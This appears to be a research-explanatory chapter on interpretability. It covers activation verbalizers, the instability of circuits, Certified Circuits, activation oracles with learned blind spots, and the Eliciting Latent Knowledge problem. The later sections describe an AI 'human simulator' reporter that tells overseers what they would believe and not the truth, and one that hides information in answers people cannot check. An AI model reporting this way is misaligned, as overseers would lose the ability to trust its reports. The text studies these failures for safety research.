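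Descriptions from an activation verbalizer suggested that the model had reached its conclusion before the drink came up. The description at the word "next" included the phrase "opens with Russian", and the one at "sitting" included "broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". The researchers then examined five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the right language appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it, and other foreign languages rarely appeared, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random.

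Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed from this that someone had translated some foreign-language training prompts into English but mistakenly left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would do better if it inferred the user's "real" language from small traces in the English, which is what the descriptions seemed to show it doing. They later found training data that matched this guess.

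The training record thus confirmed that the model had trained on mismatched pairs. This is better evidence than another plausible description, because the researchers predicted a specific and unusual mistake before they found it. It also doesn't depend on the verbalizer being reliable, since anyone with access to the data can read the pairs. But it doesn't prove that the pairs caused the switching, or that they were the only cause. To show that, Anthropic would have had to retrain the model without the pairs and see whether it still answered in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no such test.

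## How the data used to build an explanation shapes what it reports

The data used to build an explanation are separate from the model's training data, so changing them leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas retraining Claude without the mismatched pairs would have changed the model. If a different set of examples produces a different explanation, the difference comes from how the explanation was built.

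To find a direction in the loan network's activations (h1, h2) that represents "existing customer", researchers commonly subtract the average activations of everyone else from the average activations of customers. Over all eight possible applicants, the averages are (2, 0.25) for customers and (1, 0.25) for everyone else, so the direction is (1, 0). In the bank's records, where the customers are exactly the people with a steady income, the averages are (3, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the direction is (3, −0.5). The records give the same direction for "steady income", so a researcher could attach either label to it. Someone with an income but no account has activations (2, 0), which are closer to (3, 0) than to (0, 0.5), so labelling people by the nearer average would make that person an existing customer.

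### Circuits found from different examples

Programs that search for circuits have the same weakness. They typically estimate how much each connection in the network affects the output, average the estimates over a set of prompts, and keep the connections with the largest effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how much the resulting circuits depend on the prompts. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

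| Change to the prompts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Drawing a new sample, with repeats, from the same prompts | 0.56 |
| Using new prompts of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 72. Oddly, resampling did more damage than paraphrasing, even though it only repeats some prompts and omits others. However, the averages aren't strictly comparable, because the team paraphrased prompts for only two of its three tasks.

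Some of this variation is in the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated effects exactly in GPT-2, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. Estimates from the faster approximations that most researchers use varied even more. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8; the average in their own results was 0.56.

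Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the resampling problem with a better way of scoring connections, but rewording still changed the circuits. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as after "The book on the table". The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. This verb task was the only one that Méloux and colleagues had not paraphrased, which may partly explain why they found that paraphrasing had such a mild effect.

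A circuit averaged over two groups of inputs might not describe how the model handles either group. Wu and colleagues argue that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can list all the ways of wording it. In one case, they used a circuit found on one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

### How Certified Circuits works

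Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee that small changes to the examples won't change the circuit. (The certificates of Hadad and colleagues cover changes to the network's input, with the circuit already chosen.) Their method works with any program that finds circuits:

1. Delete each example with probability p_del, and find a circuit from the examples that remain.
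2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the paper), and count how often each component is in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its share of these votes is reliably above a threshold τ, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is reliably above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

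r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, r is 5.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone replaces five examples. A random deletion removes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the replacements then have no effect. They can therefore change at most 41% of the votes, so a component that had more than 95% keeps more than 54%, which is still a majority. With six replacements, the component's share could fall to about 48%.

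This argument shows only that the majority vote stays the same, but the method requires 95% of the votes to include a component. Anani and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the certified circuit itself stays the same, but the loan network is a counterexample. Suppose the examples are ten applicants with a recent default, and a program puts h2 in the circuit if it is active for more than half of those that remain. Among defaulters, h2 is active only for those without a steady income. With p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee should cover one edit.

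| Defaulters without income | Defaulters with income | Share of votes for h2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 99.4% | include |
| 9 | 1 | 96.6% | include |
| 8 | 2 | 89.2% | abstain |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | exclude |

Replacing one applicant changes the second row into the third. A large majority still favours h2, but the method now leaves it out. The guarantee holds only in the weaker sense that one edit can't turn a certified majority into a minority.

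### Accuracy, size and what stability leaves out

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2. For their main image results, they used 50 photographs for each of 100 classes. They set p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so the guarantee covers a single edit. The table shows each method's best accuracy for the classifier ResNet-101 and the share of components the method kept.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits | Components kept, ordinary / certified |
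|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% / 34% |
| Blurred photographs (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% / 42% |
| Unusual settings and poses (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% / 27% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% / 34% |
| Objects outside the network's classes (ImageNet-O) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% / 42% |

On three language tasks with GPT-2, both kinds of circuit got every ordinary test prompt right, but the certified circuits used 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary ones. The guarantees for these tasks covered 9 to 50 edits to a set of 100 prompts. Larger guarantees need more examples, because a high deletion rate would leave almost no examples in a set of 50. The extra computation is small because the program can reuse its scores for each image. Running 1,000 votes took only about 2.4 times as long as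 finding one ordinary circuit.

The accuracy gains depend on how the program scores components. With two other scoring methods, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet by only one or two percentage points. It also made little difference to a vision transformer's accuracy.

High accuracy doesn't mean that these circuits explain the network's decisions. Each circuit was scored only on images assigned to its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. On ImageNet-O, none of the network's classes is the right answer, yet the circuits scored 98%. The full network gets 93% of ImageNet-A photographs wrong, so a circuit that gets 94% of them right is mostly not reproducing the network's decisions. To explain why the network misclassified a photograph, a circuit has to make the same mistake.

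Leaving out unstable components can hide what an auditor is looking for. For digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the abstained ones responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard such cues as spurious, but an auditor would want to know if the network partly relies on wrists to recognise watches. A cue in only some of the photographs is also more likely to lose votes when the program deletes photographs at random.

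The loan example shows that two stable explanations can contradict each other. The circuit for "recent default" includes h2 if it is built from ten defaulters without incomes, but not if it is built from ten with incomes. Replacing any one defaulter in either set leaves the result unchanged, but each result describes only half of the possible defaulters.

### A blind spot learned in training

An explainer that is itself a trained model can have gaps from its training data. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, published in July 2026, examined this with copies of the language model Qwen3-8B, each trained to hide one word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Cooperative copies gave hints about the word without saying it, while strict copies refused requests to reveal it.

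For each copy, the researchers then trained an activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations. They also trained a base oracle on the original Qwen. All the oracles had the same training questions and differed only in which model's activations they learned from. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy was usually worse at reading that copy than the other oracles were. These are the averages for cooperative copies trained only on the word game.

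| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
| a copy hiding another word | 71% | 86% |
| a copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

For strict copies, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to its own word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the opposite.

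The hidden word still seemed to be represented inside the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's late-layer activations picked the right word out of the five about 93% of the time when the hiding model was giving hints, compared with 94% for the base oracle and 20% for guessing. But when the researchers passed the same activations through the oracle's output layer, which turns them into words, "leaf" typically ranked third for the base oracle and about 8,800th for the leaf oracle.

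The probe result is weaker than it looks because the probe may have recognised which copy the activations came from, not the word. Each word belonged to only two of the copies in this test, and the researchers raise the same concern about similar probes on the hiding models. Removing the oracle's training adjustments from layers 18 to 23, but not from early layers, partly restored the word's probability, which is better evidence.

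The experiment doesn't establish why the blind spot develops. One plausible reason is that traces of "leaf" were present throughout the leaf oracle's training but rarely helped it answer a question, so it learned to ignore them. If so, an oracle trained on a finished model would be worst at reporting the traits that are always present in that model, such as a hidden goal.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their oracles only on the original model and then using them on retrained versions. That wouldn't help with a trait the original model already had. Checking the oracle's confidence may not help either, because the oracles with blind spots were often confident in a wrong word. These results come from one base model and five words, so nobody knows how common such blind spots are.

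### Learning from explanations that people write or approve

An explainer trained on human explanations can learn to report what people believe about a decision, even when the model decided some other way. Camburu collected her explanations by showing people two sentences and the correct label, such as "contradiction". They highlighted the words that mattered and wrote why the label was right, so their explanations didn't describe how any network chose it.

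This matters when a network takes a shortcut. In Camburu's source data, words such as "sleeping" occur mostly in sentences that contradict the sentence before them, and earlier researchers found that a network could get 67% of the labels right from the second sentence alone. Suppose the sentences are "A woman is walking her dog" and "A woman is sleeping". A network could predict "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" and still generate the explanation that nobody can walk a dog while asleep. Training would reward both the label and the explanation.

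Camburu found that shortcuts work much less well for writing correct explanations than for choosing labels. A correct explanation is therefore some evidence that the network used both sentences, but it doesn't show that the network used both to choose the label.

Asking people to rate explanations instead of writing them has a similar effect. Suppose loan officers rate explanations of why the network approved (1, 1, 0). They believe defaults matter, so they accept "your clean record helped" and reject "a default would have made no difference", even though the second explanation is true of this network. An explainer that learns what the officers believe will get better ratings than one that reports what the network computes.

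### The honest reporter and the human simulator

The loan officers in this example are mistaken, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that training on human answers can fail even if every answer is correct. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. A part called the predictor works out what the security camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the AI chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To catch this, the developers train a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

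Their argument has five premises:

1. To predict the video accurately, the predictor must represent relevant facts that the camera doesn't show, such as tampering.
2. People can give reliable training answers only in cases where they can tell what happened.
3. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, would translate what the predictor represents into human terms.
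4. A human simulator would work out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video.
5. These two reporters give the same answers in every training case and differ only where a person would be fooled.

It follows that even a perfect training score doesn't show which reporter the developers have.

| What happens | In the training data? | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
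| The diamond stays in place | yes | still there | still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | yes | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | no | gone | still there |

This is the same underspecification problem, but in the explainer rather than the model. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training would favour the simulator, because it would reproduce them.

The argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Whether it does depends mainly on which reporter is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would naturally produce honest reporting, since the predictor has already worked out what happened and the reporter only has to translate it. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, for example as a list of what is at every point in space, the translation could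 be complicated, and imitating human judgement might be simpler.

Premise 3 also assumes that a translation exists. That seems safe for a question like where a diamond is, but less so for a vaguer one, such as whether an applicant is trustworthy.

According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results*, a contest for ways to favour the honest reporter drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded 32 prizes. A proposal could win by surviving the counterexamples ARC had already listed, even if it didn't solve the problem. ARC had a counterexample to each of these proposals.

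| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator can't distinguish two situations with the same video | The reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers and picks any situation that fits the video |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with another task | The reporter hides useful information in answers to questions that people can't check |
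| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state hardly changes | The predictor might store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Limit how many of the predictor's activations the reporter can use | Working out what a person will believe may take fewer activations than working out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state so that nobody can reconstruct the video from it | The most efficient compression may keep only what a person would believe |

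To illustrate the third proposal, suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The honest reporter gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "still there".

ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it can conceive of a single failure. Some of its counterexamples depend on assumptions it calls pessimistic, and it expects that in practice the best compression would involve honest translation in some places. These ideas might therefore work on real networks, but without a guarantee.

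Experiments provide some indirect evidence about whether activation verbalizers do more than simulate a reader of the text. In the word-hiding study, the base oracle often named a cooperative copy's word even when the copy's reply was a fixed phrase such as "I understand." A reader could not have worked out the word from that conversation, so the oracle was doing more than simulating one. By contrast, Li and colleagues' verbalizer seemed to guess fictional people's countries from their names, as a reader would. The warm start used to train natural language autoencoders even rewards simulating a reader, because it uses summaries that Claude wrote from the text alone.

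None of these experiments trained a reporter on answers from people whom the model could fool, so they don't test the case that Christiano and colleagues worry about most. The blind-spot experiment suggests that a reporter can fail without simulating anyone. The leaf oracle trained on the same questions as the base oracle and still learned to leave out the word.
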